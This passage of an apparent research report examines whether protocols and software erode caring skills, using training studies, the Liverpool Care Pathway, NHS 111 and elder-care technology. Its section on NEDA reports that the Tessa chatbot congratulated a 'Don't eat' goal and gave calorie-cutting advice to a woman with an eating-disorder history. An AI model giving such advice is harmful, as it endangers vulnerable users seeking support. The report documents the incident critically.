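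None of these counsellors had automated any part of their conversations. Their coaching had ended, or they had received none after the first two days of training. An AI copilot could weaken their skills more than the loss of coaching did, because it also takes away practice, or less if its drafts serve as good examples. We therefore can't use the rate of loss in the workshop studies to estimate the rate among people who use such a tool. The closest tests of that come from medicine, where doctors have worked with AI and then without it.

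### How much coaching keeps the skill

A modest amount of coaching prevented fading. In Schwalbe and colleagues' analysis, groups with three or four contacts after the workshop had the same skill at six months as at the end of the workshop (a change of 0.01). Groups with five to eight contacts did only slightly better (0.06). Skill rose by 0.19 in groups with at least five hours of coaching and fell by 0.06 in groups with less. Schwalbe and colleagues recommended roughly monthly sessions, and Australia's Alcohol Treatment Guidelines, in *What Are the Most Effective Methods for Training Providers*, repeat the figure of three to four contacts.

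These numbers are a reasonable starting point for a manager, but they are not a tested recommendation, because hardly any of the studies randomly assigned trainees to different amounts of coaching. Contacts, hours and weeks of coaching also tend to rise together, and the analysis could not separate their effects.

Attendance mattered at least as much as the schedule. On average, trainees missed about a third of their sessions. Skill grew by 0.12 over six months where trainees missed few sessions, but where they missed many it had dropped by 0.29 at the last follow-up, about as much as without coaching. Motivated trainees are likely both to attend and to improve, so some of that gap would probably remain if everyone attended.

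A newer review, *Effects of Training in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy and Motivational Interviewing* (2024), covers 116 studies, 20 of them in its meta-analyses. It supports the main conclusion that training with supervision changes practitioners' behaviour more than training alone does, though the samples were small and the results varied widely. It found no difference between online and face-to-face training.

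Keeping a skill is easier than reaching a good standard. Hall, Staiger and colleagues (2015), in *After 30 years of dissemination, have we achieved sustained practice change*, looked for studies in which at least three-quarters of the clinicians were proficient at follow-up. Only two of the 11 studies with usable figures qualified, and one of them was the study of three smoking counsellors. In the other, clinicians who had not reached the standard after a web course went on to a workshop and then individual supervision, and 81% were proficient after 24 weeks. Both studies kept checking clinicians' competence and training them until they were competent.

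It is less clear what happens when coaching stops, because few studies have followed trainees for long enough. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of the method in veterinary practice, describes a discouraging example. Swedish dairy vets had 36 hours of workshops over six months, with feedback on recorded conversations. Only 29% reached moderate competence, and the gains did not last without continued practice and support. If that is typical, an organisation has to budget for ongoing coaching.

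Much of the cost comes from recording sessions and paying people to score them. Software could reduce it. *Motivational interviewing skills practice enhanced with artificial intelligence* (Hershberger, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes using AI both to measure medical students' skills and to help teach them. Attendance is another obstacle. In an earlier pilot with probation counsellors, Miller's team offered up to six free coaching sessions at the counsellors' own workplace, and the median number attended was zero.

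## The Liverpool Care Pathway for dying patients

The training studies suggest that a short course loses much of its effect within months if nobody coaches people afterwards. In the 2000s, hospitals in England gave their staff the Liverpool Care Pathway, a written protocol for the last hours or days of life, sometimes with no more than an hour's lecture on how to use it. Its designers wanted to bring hospice care to ordinary wards, including honest and gentle conversations with patients and families. In July 2013, *More Care, Less Pathway*, the report of the Independent Review of the Liverpool Care Pathway, recommended that the National Health Service (NHS) phase it out.

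The evidence consists mainly of relatives' accounts of the care and the opinions of staff. Nobody scored these doctors and nurses at the bedside, whereas raters did score the Vanderbilt therapists and the motivational interviewing trainees.

### The steps of the pathway

The Royal Liverpool University Hospital and the Marie Curie Hospice in Liverpool developed the pathway in the 1990s, at first for people with cancer. About half of all deaths in Britain happened in hospital, where there were too few specialists in palliative care (care that aims to relieve suffering rather than cure) to see every dying patient. *The Liverpool Care Pathway for the Dying Patient* (Seymour and Clark, 2018) describes the pathway as a way to pass the specialists' approach on to other staff.

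A patient's doctors and nurses first had to agree that the patient was dying. In the early versions, they looked for at least two of four signs: the patient was bedridden, was semi-comatose, could take only sips of fluid, or could no longer take tablets. In 2008 Adrian Treloar, an old-age psychiatrist, objected that these criteria did not suit frail older people, whose decline is harder to predict. The last version, issued in December 2009, replaced the four signs with a flow chart.

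Staff then planned the patient's care around goals that covered physical, psychological, social and spiritual needs. They stopped tests and treatments that no longer helped, prescribed drugs in advance for symptoms such as pain and agitation, and explained the plan to the patient and family. They were supposed to reassess symptoms every four hours, and the whole team had to review the case at least every three days. If the patient improved, staff could go back to ordinary treatment.

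Staff recorded all of this on one form, which replaced the separate medical and nursing notes. The form set goals but left the wording of conversations to staff, unlike helpline software that fixes the questions a call handler asks. It also had a section for recording how and why staff had departed from the plan. The pathway's designers saw this section as the safeguard that kept a standard procedure flexible. When staff used the form as intended, a nurse still had to judge whether each goal suited the patient.

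### Targets and payments

In 2004 the government began a three-year, £12 million programme to improve end-of-life care, which recommended the pathway as one of three tools. Its 2008 strategy strongly recommended that hospitals use the pathway wherever patients were likely to die, and that they audit its use.

Some hospitals were also paid for using the pathway. Local NHS funders could tie part of a hospital's income to agreed goals, and in some areas one goal was the percentage of dying patients on the pathway. The Independent's *85% of hospital trusts adopt controversial end-of-life care regime* reported figures that the Daily Telegraph had obtained from 72 trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. Of these, 85% used the pathway, and almost two-thirds of those trusts had received such payments, totalling millions of pounds. Dudley Group NHS Foundation Trust (2020) reported a payment of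 £309,000 for 2010/11.

Some critics suspected that the payments led hospitals to hurry patients towards death. In a 2013 survey of 647 hospital doctors by the BMJ and Channel 4, 98% said that money played no part in decisions to use the pathway, although 58% disagreed with such incentives in principle. The payments more plausibly encouraged box-ticking, since payments of this kind reward a hospital for putting patients on the pathway whether or not anyone has talked with them. The review panel thought the payments may well have had this effect.

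### What the Neuberger review found

From 2009 the Daily Telegraph, and later the Daily Mail, ran stories that blamed the pathway for neglecting and killing patients. In January 2013 the care minister, Norman Lamb, announced a review. Baroness Julia Neuberger, a rabbi and former head of the King's Fund, a health think tank, chaired it.

The panel received 483 submissions from members of the public, most of them relatives or carers of people who had been on the pathway, 91 from health and care professionals and 36 from organisations. It met another 113 members of the public at four sessions and considered hospital complaints, surveys of professionals and a review of the research. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, and the panel asked for evidence after months of hostile newspaper coverage. It also lacked the clinical information to judge individual cases. Its evidence therefore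 can't show how often care went wrong, but it includes detailed accounts of what happened when it did.

The panel concluded that patients died peacefully and with dignity when staff used the pathway properly. Many relatives were grateful for it, and one family believed it had given staff the confidence to prepare relatives for the death. Hospices in particular used it well. They have more staff per patient and talk openly with families from the start, and their staff treated the form as a set of reminders. Hospices often took patients off the pathway, since around one in ten people who seem to be dying rally for a while.

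The panel found that staff on hospital wards where care was already poor sometimes used the pathway as a tick-box exercise. Families repeatedly said that proper assessments of the patient stopped once the pathway began. Staff then seemed to withhold food and fluids and start a syringe driver, a small pump that gives drugs continuously, whether or not the patient was in pain. The pathway told staff to help patients drink for as long as they could. One consultant described a professor of surgery who tended to end discussions of certain patients with the words "this patient is unfit for surgery, so LCP".

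Conversations with families suffered too. Some relatives were given a leaflet with "Liverpool Care Pathway" on the cover and no explanation, and others learned in a corridor that someone they loved was dying. The panel saw forms on which staff had left the sections about relatives blank, and others that recorded discussions the relatives said had never taken place. It accepted that a record gives only its author's view and that distressed families may not take in what they hear. But an entry saying that someone has spoken to the family looks much the same whether the talk was careful or hurried, so a manager who checked only the forms could conclude that the family had been well looked after in either case.

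In Vanderbilt II, the manual may have drawn experienced therapists' attention away from the patient and to the procedure. Something similar may have happened with the pathway, but it is unclear how much skill its staff had to begin with. The panel noted that hospital care of dying people was variable and often poor before the pathway became widespread. A junior doctor who ticked a box instead of talking to a patient's daughter may never have learned to have that conversation. The panel's evidence supports the claim that, on weak wards, a protocol can hide missing skill and replace judgement. It doesn't show that any worker lost an ability, because nobody measured what staff could do before they used the pathway or without it.

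The Independent Review of the Liverpool Care Pathway reported that, nearly ten years after the pathway began to spread, nobody had formally and independently tested it by following patients forward in time. The research review that informed the panel found no strong evidence of either benefit or harm. The panel also said there was too little evidence on whether staff who used the pathway were competent to care for dying people, and on which kinds of training made the pathway work.

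It nevertheless recommended ending the payments and replacing the pathway within six to twelve months with an individual care plan for each patient. In the press notice *The Liverpool Care Pathway should be replaced* (2013), Neuberger said it was too late to "get it used properly by everybody".

### What hospital staff thought of it

Staff at one large London hospital had described the same problem four years earlier. In *'It doesn't do the care for you'*, Sleeman, Koffman and colleagues (2015) analysed interviews from 2009 with 25 professionals, including 13 nurses and six intensive care doctors, about care pathways for dying patients, particularly the Liverpool one.

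Many staff valued the pathway's clarity. Nurses said that with a pathway everyone knew what the plan was, which helped most at weekends and when staff changed often. One senior doctor thought that the form could save a ten-minute discussion at handover. The form also made death an acceptable outcome on a ward that otherwise aimed at cure. Some staff put it by the bed before filling it in, to signal that the aim of care had changed.

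Others thought that the same clarity discouraged thinking. A senior intensive care doctor worried about "people switching off their brains", and a senior nurse warned that the documentation doesn't do the caring. A physician admitted that once a patient was on the pathway, "you've switched off and you've handed the patient over". Participants described benefits only for staff, and none said that pathways gave patients better deaths.

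The more senior clinicians raised these dangers, while the clarity appealed especially to junior staff. Experienced doctors can probably see what a form leaves out because they learned to care for dying patients without it. Juniors who start with the form may never acquire the same judgement, a concern Bainbridge reported about later generations of plant operators. Interviews at a single point in time can't show whether they do. The few interviewees who mentioned training in palliative care said it had often been about how to fill in the paperwork.

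These are opinions from one hospital, and intensive care staff are over-represented. The interviews took place long before the review, so the staff were not repeating its findings. However, Sleeman and colleagues published their analysis two years after the review, and its criticisms may have influenced which themes they drew out.

### Whether the fault lay in the pathway or the wards

Defenders of the pathway blamed the conditions in which staff used it, and the panel found plenty of evidence for this view. Hospitals were running at about 90% of capacity, against a recommended 85%. Palliative care teams were small, mostly gave only advice, and usually worked weekday office hours. Some hospitals left the form to the most junior doctor, who might complete it at three in the morning.

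The designers recommended supporting the form with six to twelve months of preparation in each hospital, continuing education, and facilitators with palliative care expertise who helped ward staff use it. A 2011 review of 26 studies, summarised by Seymour and Clark, found that good facilitators were central to using the pathway safely. But the number of facilitators in the UK fell over time because hospitals tended to employ them only while introducing the pathway. The motivational interviewing studies are a reason to expect problems once such support ends.

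On this view, abolishing the pathway removed a useful guide and left the real problem in place. In a BMJ editorial, Sleeman and Collis argued that the decision rested on little more than accumulated anecdotes. They noted that no prospective evidence showed the pathway caused harm, so withdrawing it could not be assumed to improve care. Mackintosh, a palliative medicine specialist, wrote that the pathway did not spell out much of what specialists do in practice. Specialists could infer what was missing, but less skilled staff took the pathway to mean that every patient should be treated the same way.

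Mackintosh's point also counts against the pathway. Its designers meant it for doctors and nurses who were not experts in palliative care. If it works safely only for people who already know what it leaves out, it can't make up for a shortage of those people. Better training might have solved this, but staff trained well enough to use the form with judgement would have needed it much less.

### The Italian trial

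A trial in Italy came closest to testing the pathway with the support that its designers recommended. Costantini led the trial and planned it with colleagues before the worst of the British controversy. *The effectiveness of the Liverpool care pathway* (Costantini, Ottonelli and colleagues, 2011) describes the design, which paired medical wards from different hospitals and randomly chose which of them would adopt the pathway. The results appeared three months after the Neuberger review (Sleeman, 2013, *Dying people need care, not just care plans*).

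*Liverpool Care Pathway for patients with cancer in hospital* (2014) reports on 16 general medicine wards. Staff on the pathway wards received training, and the other wards carried on as usual. The researchers identified 308 patients who died of cancer in the six months after the training and, for 232 of them, interviewed a family member about the quality of care.

Families on the pathway wards rated care at 70.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 63.0 on the other wards. The difference of about 7.6 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.186). Its 95% confidence interval ran from 3.6 points worse to 18.7 points better, so the pathway may have had a large benefit or none. The trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 points or more, roughly twice the one it found.

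The systematic review *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes* reports improvements in two of the trial's nine secondary outcomes, respect for the patient and control of breathlessness. Emotional support was one of the seven that did not clearly improve. Patients on the pathway wards did not die sooner or receive different drugs. This is evidence against the newspapers' worst accusations, at least where staff had training.

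The trial is weaker evidence about the English wards that worried the Neuberger panel, because every ward in it had access to a specialist palliative care team and all the patients had cancer, the disease the pathway was first written for. Families also rated the care as a whole, so a better score could reflect better-organised treatment as much as more skilful conversation.

A later randomised trial tested a programme based on the pathway but revised to address the criticisms. Nurses rated patients as more comfortable, but relatives were no more satisfied with the care. Nurses on the wards that used the programme probably knew they were using it, which may have raised their ratings.

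### What replaced the pathway

Hospitals in England were due to stop using the pathway by July 2014. A coalition of 21 national organisations replaced it with five priorities for care. Under these, staff should recognise and say clearly that someone may be dying, communicate sensitively, involve the dying person and those close to them in decisions, attend to the family's needs, and agree an individual plan of care. The plan covers food and drink, symptoms, and psychological, social and spiritual support. In December 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, published a guideline that attributed many of the pathway's problems to poor or indiscriminate use and a lack of training and supervision.

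Some of the incentives disappeared as well. Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's *End of life payments* (2019) states that in 2016 the hospital had no target for the number of patients on individual care plans and received no payment for using them. But in late 2015 a committee of MPs heard that some places were still using thinly disguised versions of the pathway.

Seymour and Clark criticised the new guidance for emphasising values while giving little practical instruction. They concluded that it "replaced one set of deficiencies with another". A nurse alone on a night shift may well find "communicate sensitively" less useful than a prompt to check whether the patient is in pain. A hurried doctor can also copy the same "individual" care plan from one patient to the next.

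The national audits from the pathway years could not show whether care was better with or without the pathway, because they mostly checked whether staff had completed particular steps. The Neuberger panel asked instead for assessments based on the experience of patients and relatives. The National Audit of Care at the End of Life combines reviews of case notes with a survey of bereaved people, which is a better measure of care. But it began in 2018, four years after the pathway ended, so it cannot compare the same wards with and without the pathway.

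The abolition was also a missed chance to test for erosion. Within about a year, hospitals across England withdrew a tool that many of their staff had used for years, a step missing from Vanderbilt II. Researchers could have learned whether unassisted skill had suffered by recording the same staff talking with dying patients and their families before and after the change. Seymour and Clark's history mentions no such study.

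## Helplines that moved work from trained staff to software

The Liverpool Care Pathway left dying patients in the care of doctors and nurses, even if some of them used the form badly. Helpline software can let an employer give conversations to people with much less training, or replace people altogether. England's health service replaced a nurse-led advice line with one where people without clinical qualifications take the calls. In 2023 a US charity closed its helpline for people with eating disorders while promoting a chatbot. Both changes reduced human capacity by taking skilled people off the phones. They don't show that any individual lost skill, and the English evidence partly suggests otherwise.

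### From NHS Direct to NHS 111

On NHS Direct, a national phone line that began in 1997, nurses used software to help them assess callers. Comforting people was part of the job, and *Continuities in caring?* (Waddington and Weir, 2008) examines this "emotion work" at one of the service's call centres. NHS Direct's successor, NHS 111, is a free number for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success?* (Pope, Turnbull and colleagues) dates its pilots to 2010 and its official launch to February 2014, a month before NHS Direct closed.

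On NHS 111, call advisers use NHS Pathways, a program that sets the questions. The adviser identifies the caller's main symptom and selects an answer to each question. The answers lead to an outcome, such as an ambulance, an appointment, a trip to the pharmacy or advice on self-care. Advisers can reword questions with the help of notes in the program, but only a clinical adviser, typically a nurse or paramedic, can make an outcome less urgent. Clinical advisers also take calls from people who have complicated histories or reject the outcome.

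The obvious attraction was cost. In *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (Pope, Halford and colleagues, 2013), a call handler at an out-of-hours doctors' service that used the same program said that handlers did the first assessment for "half the price" of a nurse, after 60 hours of training. That was one worker's estimate, and it left out the clinical advisers, supervisors, trainers and auditors who support the handlers. Because of this support, *The work, workforce, technology and organisational implications of the ‘111’ single point* (Turnbull, Pope and colleagues, 2014) concluded that the change did not simply replace nurses with cheaper staff.

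### What happened at the pilot sites

*Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and Knowles, 2013) compared four pilot areas with three areas without the new line, using 36 months of routine records. In its first year the service assessed 277,163 calls from a population of 1.8 million. Overall, it neither reduced emergency calls nor steered patients away from emergency departments, the two effects planners had hoped for. Ambulances went to 2.9% more incidents (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%). Monthly activity across emergency and urgent care rose by 4.7% to 12%, depending on the site.

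Calls to NHS Direct, the nurses' line, fell by only 19.3% in the pilot areas, so the study mostly tested the effect of adding a new line alongside it. Activity still rose, however, when Turner and colleagues assumed that NHS 111 would eventually take over all the calls to NHS Direct and out-of-hours doctors. The study also measured only the use of services, which doesn't show how skilled the handlers were at supporting callers. A handler could reassure a frightened caller very well and still send an unnecessary ambulance. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (2024) reports that the pilot evaluation found callers were generally satisfied and followed the advice, but satisfaction doesn't measure skill either.

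### Skills the software did not contain

Pope and colleagues spent nearly 500 hours watching people use NHS Pathways before the national launch, in a 999 ambulance control room, a new urgent care line and the out-of-hours doctors' service. The 999 handlers had feared that the program would "de-skill" them. Previously, they had usually taken a name and address and sent an ambulance. With the program they had longer, often very difficult conversations, and the researchers concluded that the handlers had gained skill.

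One handler sent an ambulance that the program had not recommended to an anxious elderly woman. The woman had trouble hearing and speaking, and she had already talked to two services. The handler thought sending her on to a third would distress her further, and called the decision "naughty". An audit that checked only whether handlers followed the program would presumably count this as a mistake, though it was arguably the most attentive thing the handler could have done.

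Turnbull and colleagues, from the same research group, then observed five NHS 111 sites for 356 hours. They found that advisers translated between the program and the caller. A parent who hears the question "is the child floppy and lifeless?" may say yes about a child who is only sleepy, so one adviser would keep chatting and ask whether the child was like a ragdoll. Many callers had no urgent medical need and wanted reassurance or someone to talk to. Once advisers had ruled out a medical problem, some comforted these callers in their own words, without a prompt from the program.

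Advisers learned to do this on the job, from colleagues, from the clinicians in the room, and from the program's notes, where they found new ways to put a question. New advisers often sent more ambulances, partly because they hadn't yet learned to probe. Experience brought risks too. One adviser who knew the questions by heart admitted he might sometimes miss something, and another said that rewording a question could "convince someone" to give a different answer.

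Staff attitudes to callers varied between sites using the same software. Staff at the two sites run by ambulance services talked less about the emotional side of the work, while those at the two sites with a background in out-of-hours care emphasized the patient's experience more. Managers and local culture therefore seem to have influenced attitudes as well as the software.

This is good evidence that handlers used relational skills that nobody had programmed. It is weaker evidence that their skills improved, because the researchers did not score conversations before and after the change or test handlers without the program. Most of the handlers' earlier work had been brief message-taking, so an improvement would not necessarily make them as skilled as a nurse. In Turnbull and colleagues' survey, 70% of non-clinical staff agreed that handlers could safely assess calls with NHS Pathways,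 but only 27% of clinicians did. Both groups were answering about their own roles, and fewer than half of the staff replied.

The findings on nurses are less encouraging. They were no longer on the line at the start of each call. Clinical advisers were supposed to check the handler's assessment and carry on from there, which one nurse compared to "starting a book halfway through". A nurse who mostly joins calls in the middle gets less practice at opening a conversation with a frightened stranger. That could lead to skill decay, but none of these studies measured it. The researchers also did not follow the NHS Direct nurses, and any who moved to a ward or clinic would still have comforted patients every day.

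### Call quality and staffing since 2020

Clinicians remain a large part of NHS 111. Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers* reported that, in the week the pilot results appeared, NHS England announced an overhaul to give callers more access to clinicians. A decade later, about half of callers went on to a clinician after the first assessment, according to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (2023). In most other countries, a clinician assesses the caller directly.

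Research on call quality has focused on whether callers end up in the right place. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (2025) cites work by Lewis and colleagues in which 11% of people NHS 111 advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Hospitals admitted 37% of that group, or about 4% of everyone who received the advice. Some of these people may have got worse after a sound assessment. Fewer than 70% of people the service referred to an ambulance or told to go to an emergency department went to one. These figures don't measure how well handlers listened, but the service audits its calls, and a researcher could score recordings for empathy as well as accuracy.

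In 2022 nearly 3.7 million people, about 18% of callers to NHS 111, ended the call before speaking to a handler, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (2026). Slow answering may be one reason. The figure is evidence that software and cheaper staff have not solved the problem of getting callers through. It is also the strongest argument for using them, since a line staffed only by nurses would probably have answered fewer people for the same money.

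The organisation can also lose skilled handlers. Healthcare Management's *Abuse and staff shortages causing NHS call handlers to quit* describes a survey by Unison in which 72% of respondents wanted better pay and 69% said extra staff would make them more likely to stay. Unison, as a trade union, has an interest in publicising such results. But if handlers learn to translate and reassure through experience, high turnover will keep the organisation's overall skill low even if those who stay lose none of theirs.

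Patients can also use the system without speaking to anyone at first. The NHS 111 Online website asks about their symptoms and offers some of them a call back from a health professional. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports 661,987 completed sessions in April 2024. The website can direct many people to a service at any hour, but it has no adviser to notice when someone mainly wants to talk.

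### The closure of the eating disorders helpline

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run a helpline since 1999. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. It was run by five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from an eating disorder. One volunteer recalled an 11-year-old girl in Greece who was terrified of telling her parents and was reassured on the helpline that the illness was not her fault.

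NEDA had serious reasons for closing the helpline. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The volunteers had no crisis training, and managers said new legal duties to report such cases had raised the charity's insurance costs. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days, which limited how much even skilled listeners could help.

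The workers gave a different account. They had petitioned management in September 2022, and their statement in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (2023) accused NEDA of failing to act on concerns it knew were valid. They voted 4–0 to join a union, which the federal labour relations board, the NLRB (2023), certified on 27 March 2023. Four days later NEDA told its five helpline staff that they would lose their jobs in June. It denied that the job cuts were connected to the union. NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) lists a charge against the charity in May, but the board approved the charge's withdrawal on 31 May and closed the case.

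In the call on 31 March, the chair of NEDA's board told staff about "a transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around 1 June. The chief executive, Liz Thompson, wrote to volunteers the same day that the charity would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology. On 7 June, after Tessa had failed, Thompson said that people had confused two separate decisions and that NEDA had never meant to suggest that the chatbot could offer the same human connection. Her account is hard to reconcile with the March messages.

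Tessa could not have done the helpline's work even if it had worked as designed. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St Louis, led the team that built it with NEDA's funding. It was a course on body image that lasted several weeks and used prewritten replies. In a small study, college students who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than a comparison group, and the difference remained six months later. That helps people who might never see a therapist, and only about 20% of people with eating disorders get formal help. But Fitzsimmons-Craft did not regard Tessa as "a listening ear". Her team had also found that the chatbot congratulated a user who gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal.

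In 2022 Cass, the company that operated the chatbot Tessa, added generative AI, which could write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, while Thompson said the company had never told NEDA. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it gave her advice on losing one to two pounds a week by cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day.

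NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots. It said that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*). By 1 June, NEDA had neither a chatbot nor a staffed helpline. The helpline had already stopped taking new requests when Tessa went offline and, according to NEDA's closure notice, was due to close on 1 June.

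### Whether a staffed line returned

NEDA has not reopened its helpline. Its *Get Help* page directs people to lines run by other organisations, and in August 2026 UNC's resource page, *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, still listed the helpline as discontinued.

Another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, took over NEDA's phone number. Its *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) says calls now go to the Alliance's own line, where licensed therapists answer. Calls to that line had risen by 75% in a year. Callers who get through therefore probably reach someone with more formal training than a NEDA volunteer, though perhaps without the volunteer's experience of recovery.

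The National Alliance for Eating Disorders' helpline is much smaller. It answered 6,302 calls in 2024 (*Our 2024 Impact*, 2024), less than a tenth of the number of people who used NEDA's helpline in 2022. The comparison is rough because NEDA's figure includes people who used its online service. Some of NEDA's former users have probably turned to other helplines, and others may have stopped looking for someone to talk to.

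There is no evidence that NEDA's staff or volunteers had become worse at listening. Five people lost paid jobs, and a much larger group of volunteers lost the place where they practised. Some volunteers were students, and one of them, Faith Fischetti, was about to start a master's degree in social work. Closing the line may have left other caring jobs with fewer experienced recruits. Fischetti asked why the charity couldn't keep people for support and use a chatbot to screen users at any hour.

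## Digital systems and robots in elder care

A chatbot can replace a helpline volunteer, but someone still has to wash, feed and lift a frail nursing-home resident. Employers in elder care have therefore mostly used technology for tasks such as keeping records, planning visits and watching for falls. Carers still provide the human contact, but the technology may leave them with more or less time and attention for it. Most care workers in a Swedish study described having less. Economists who surveyed Japanese nursing homes found more staff and fewer bed sores in homes with robots, while an anthropologist who watched one Japanese home try out three robots found that they created extra work.

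### Alarms, apps and paper in Sweden

Between September 2024 and February 2025, Frennert and Skagert held eight two-hour workshops with 45 care workers in four Swedish municipalities. Each municipality supplied one home care team and one nursing home team. Nearly all the workers were assistant nurses, most had more than ten years' experience in elder care, and no managers attended. The moderators acted out pairs of short interviews with an imaginary assistant nurse. In each pair, technology expanded the nurse's skills in one interview and eroded them in the other. The workers then discussed which version matched their own jobs, who benefited and who ended up with more work.

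Frennert and Skagert then sorted the workers' accounts into upskilling, reskilling and deskilling. The same task could fall into different categories. Fixing a resident's phone was reskilling if the employer treated it as part of the job and allowed time for it, but it moved towards deskilling if carers had to squeeze it in. Interruptions and duplicate records also counted as deskilling.

Deskilling in this study "did not mean a loss of ability". The two researchers interpreted workers' accounts of their working conditions and did not measure how well the carers listened or comforted people.

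Only one of the eight teams described upskilling. Its members cared for people at home and used a single smartphone system for care plans, medication, schedules, alarms and door locks. When carers wrote up a visit straight away, whoever came next had current information. The records also gave carers some influence over their timetable. If a morning visit scheduled for 30 minutes took 50, a worker could record this and ask the official who allocated the time for a longer slot. Braverman described managers taking the planning of work away from the people who did it, and this team had regained a little of that planning.

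A call centre received the team's alarms first, judged how urgent they were and then contacted the carer closest to the person. Instead of going to the shops, carers now also ordered groceries on a tablet, with the person beside them choosing. One carer said they spent the time saved with the people in their care.

Most of the other teams had added new systems but kept the old ones. One home care team's medication app showed that a dose was due at eight o'clock but not how many tablets to give, so carers still checked a paper list. Nursing home staff moved between a desktop computer, several separate databases and handwritten notes. One worker coped by reading only certain colleagues' notes.

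Carers complained most often about alarms. In several teams, the alarms went straight to whoever was on duty, who often couldn't tell which ones were urgent. "You always think, maybe this is the one alarm you should not ignore," said a home care worker. In one nursing home, residents who heard the pinging told the carer that she had to go and that the conversation should stop. One worker answered "No. Absolutely not" when the researchers asked whether sensors and cameras had freed any time.

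Carers had also become unofficial technicians for residents' phones, televisions and remote controls. Many had taught themselves to use the new systems, and new colleagues learned by following someone around.

Some caregivers used ordinary technology with skill. One played the Rolling Stones and ABBA to people who were hard to settle. Another put on a television programme, watched whether residents sang along, and tried something else if they didn't. A third found it easier to talk about what was on the screen than to think of a topic to discuss with someone from another generation. Robotic pets had a more mixed reception. One resident was upset by a malfunctioning robotic bird that would not stop quivering, and put it in his coffee.

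Municipal officials had helped choose the teams, and the paired scenarios may have encouraged workers to think in terms of gain and loss. The researchers did not interview the older people. Only one team succeeded, so it is impossible to tell how much of its success came from the integrated system and how much from its members or managers. Other Swedish evidence supports the complaint about time, though. One of the 14 home healthcare nurses interviewed for *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare* estimated that documentation and digital systems took up half to three-quarters of working time.

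### Nurses at a hospital in Nanjing

For *How nursing informatization impacts nurses' humanistic caring* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues interviewed 14 nurses at a large Chinese hospital about electronic records, monitors and other digital systems. Only four worked in geriatrics, so the study covers more than elder care.

The nurses said that small occasions for contact had disappeared along with the tasks that created them. One said that nurses used to take blood pressure by hand, but now might glance at a monitor, see a normal reading and walk away. Taking it by hand keeps a nurse at the bedside for a minute or so, long enough for a patient to mention a worry. Another said that comforting patients through touch was becoming rare. A nurse with 33 years' experience said, "I have known patients' data, but I may not truly understand the patient."

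The same systems also gave one nurse more time to listen to patients once she became proficient, although she admitted she had been tempted to depend on the machines. Another nurse used the follow-up system to stay in touch with a discharged patient for five years.

Some of the nurses had come to see caring differently. One suggested that solving a patient's problem faster with digital tools might be a better form of humanistic care. Another said that professionalism came first and that care showed "invisibly" in solved problems. A patient in pain may well agree, but this view could also shrink expectations of care without anyone noticing, a danger that Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues warned about with AI companies.

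These are the opinions of 14 nurses at one hospital. Liu and colleagues did not interview patients or observe the nurses at work, and they excluded trainees, whose skills are still forming and who may lose the most if software takes away chances to practise.

### Staffing and care quality in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has a severe shortage of care workers, which officials expect to reach 570,000 by 2040. Its government has subsidised care robots since the 2010s. The official definition of a robot is broad enough to include bed monitors that alert staff when a resident gets up or falls.

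Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 26% of them used some kind of robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, in 14.9% of homes. Another 7.7% had robots that help staff move residents, for example from bed to wheelchair, and only 2.8% had communication robots meant to comfort or interact with residents. (Some homes had more than one kind.)

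Nursing homes that buy robots may be better run or more desperate for staff than other homes, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used regional differences in subsidies to estimate the robots' effect on staffing. Each prefecture, or regional government, planned how many robots it would help nursing homes buy, and homes in prefectures with more generous plans were more likely to have one. If the plans affected staffing only through the robots, the staffing differences associated with the plans can be attributed to the robots.

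The table compares homes with and without robots. The figures in both columns are adjusted for differences between homes, such as size and residents' needs. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| | Ordinary comparison | Estimate based on subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% more* | 28% more |
| All nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| Care workers on regular contracts | 3% more* | 8% fewer* |
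| Care workers on non-regular contracts | 8% more* | about double |
| Homes reporting a problem keeping staff | 2 points lower* | 26 points lower |

In the subsidy-based estimates, all the extra staff were on non-regular contracts, which are often temporary or part-time and offer fewer benefits. A home that replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers has more staff but not necessarily more hours of care. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours, so their results don't show whether hours of human care rose.

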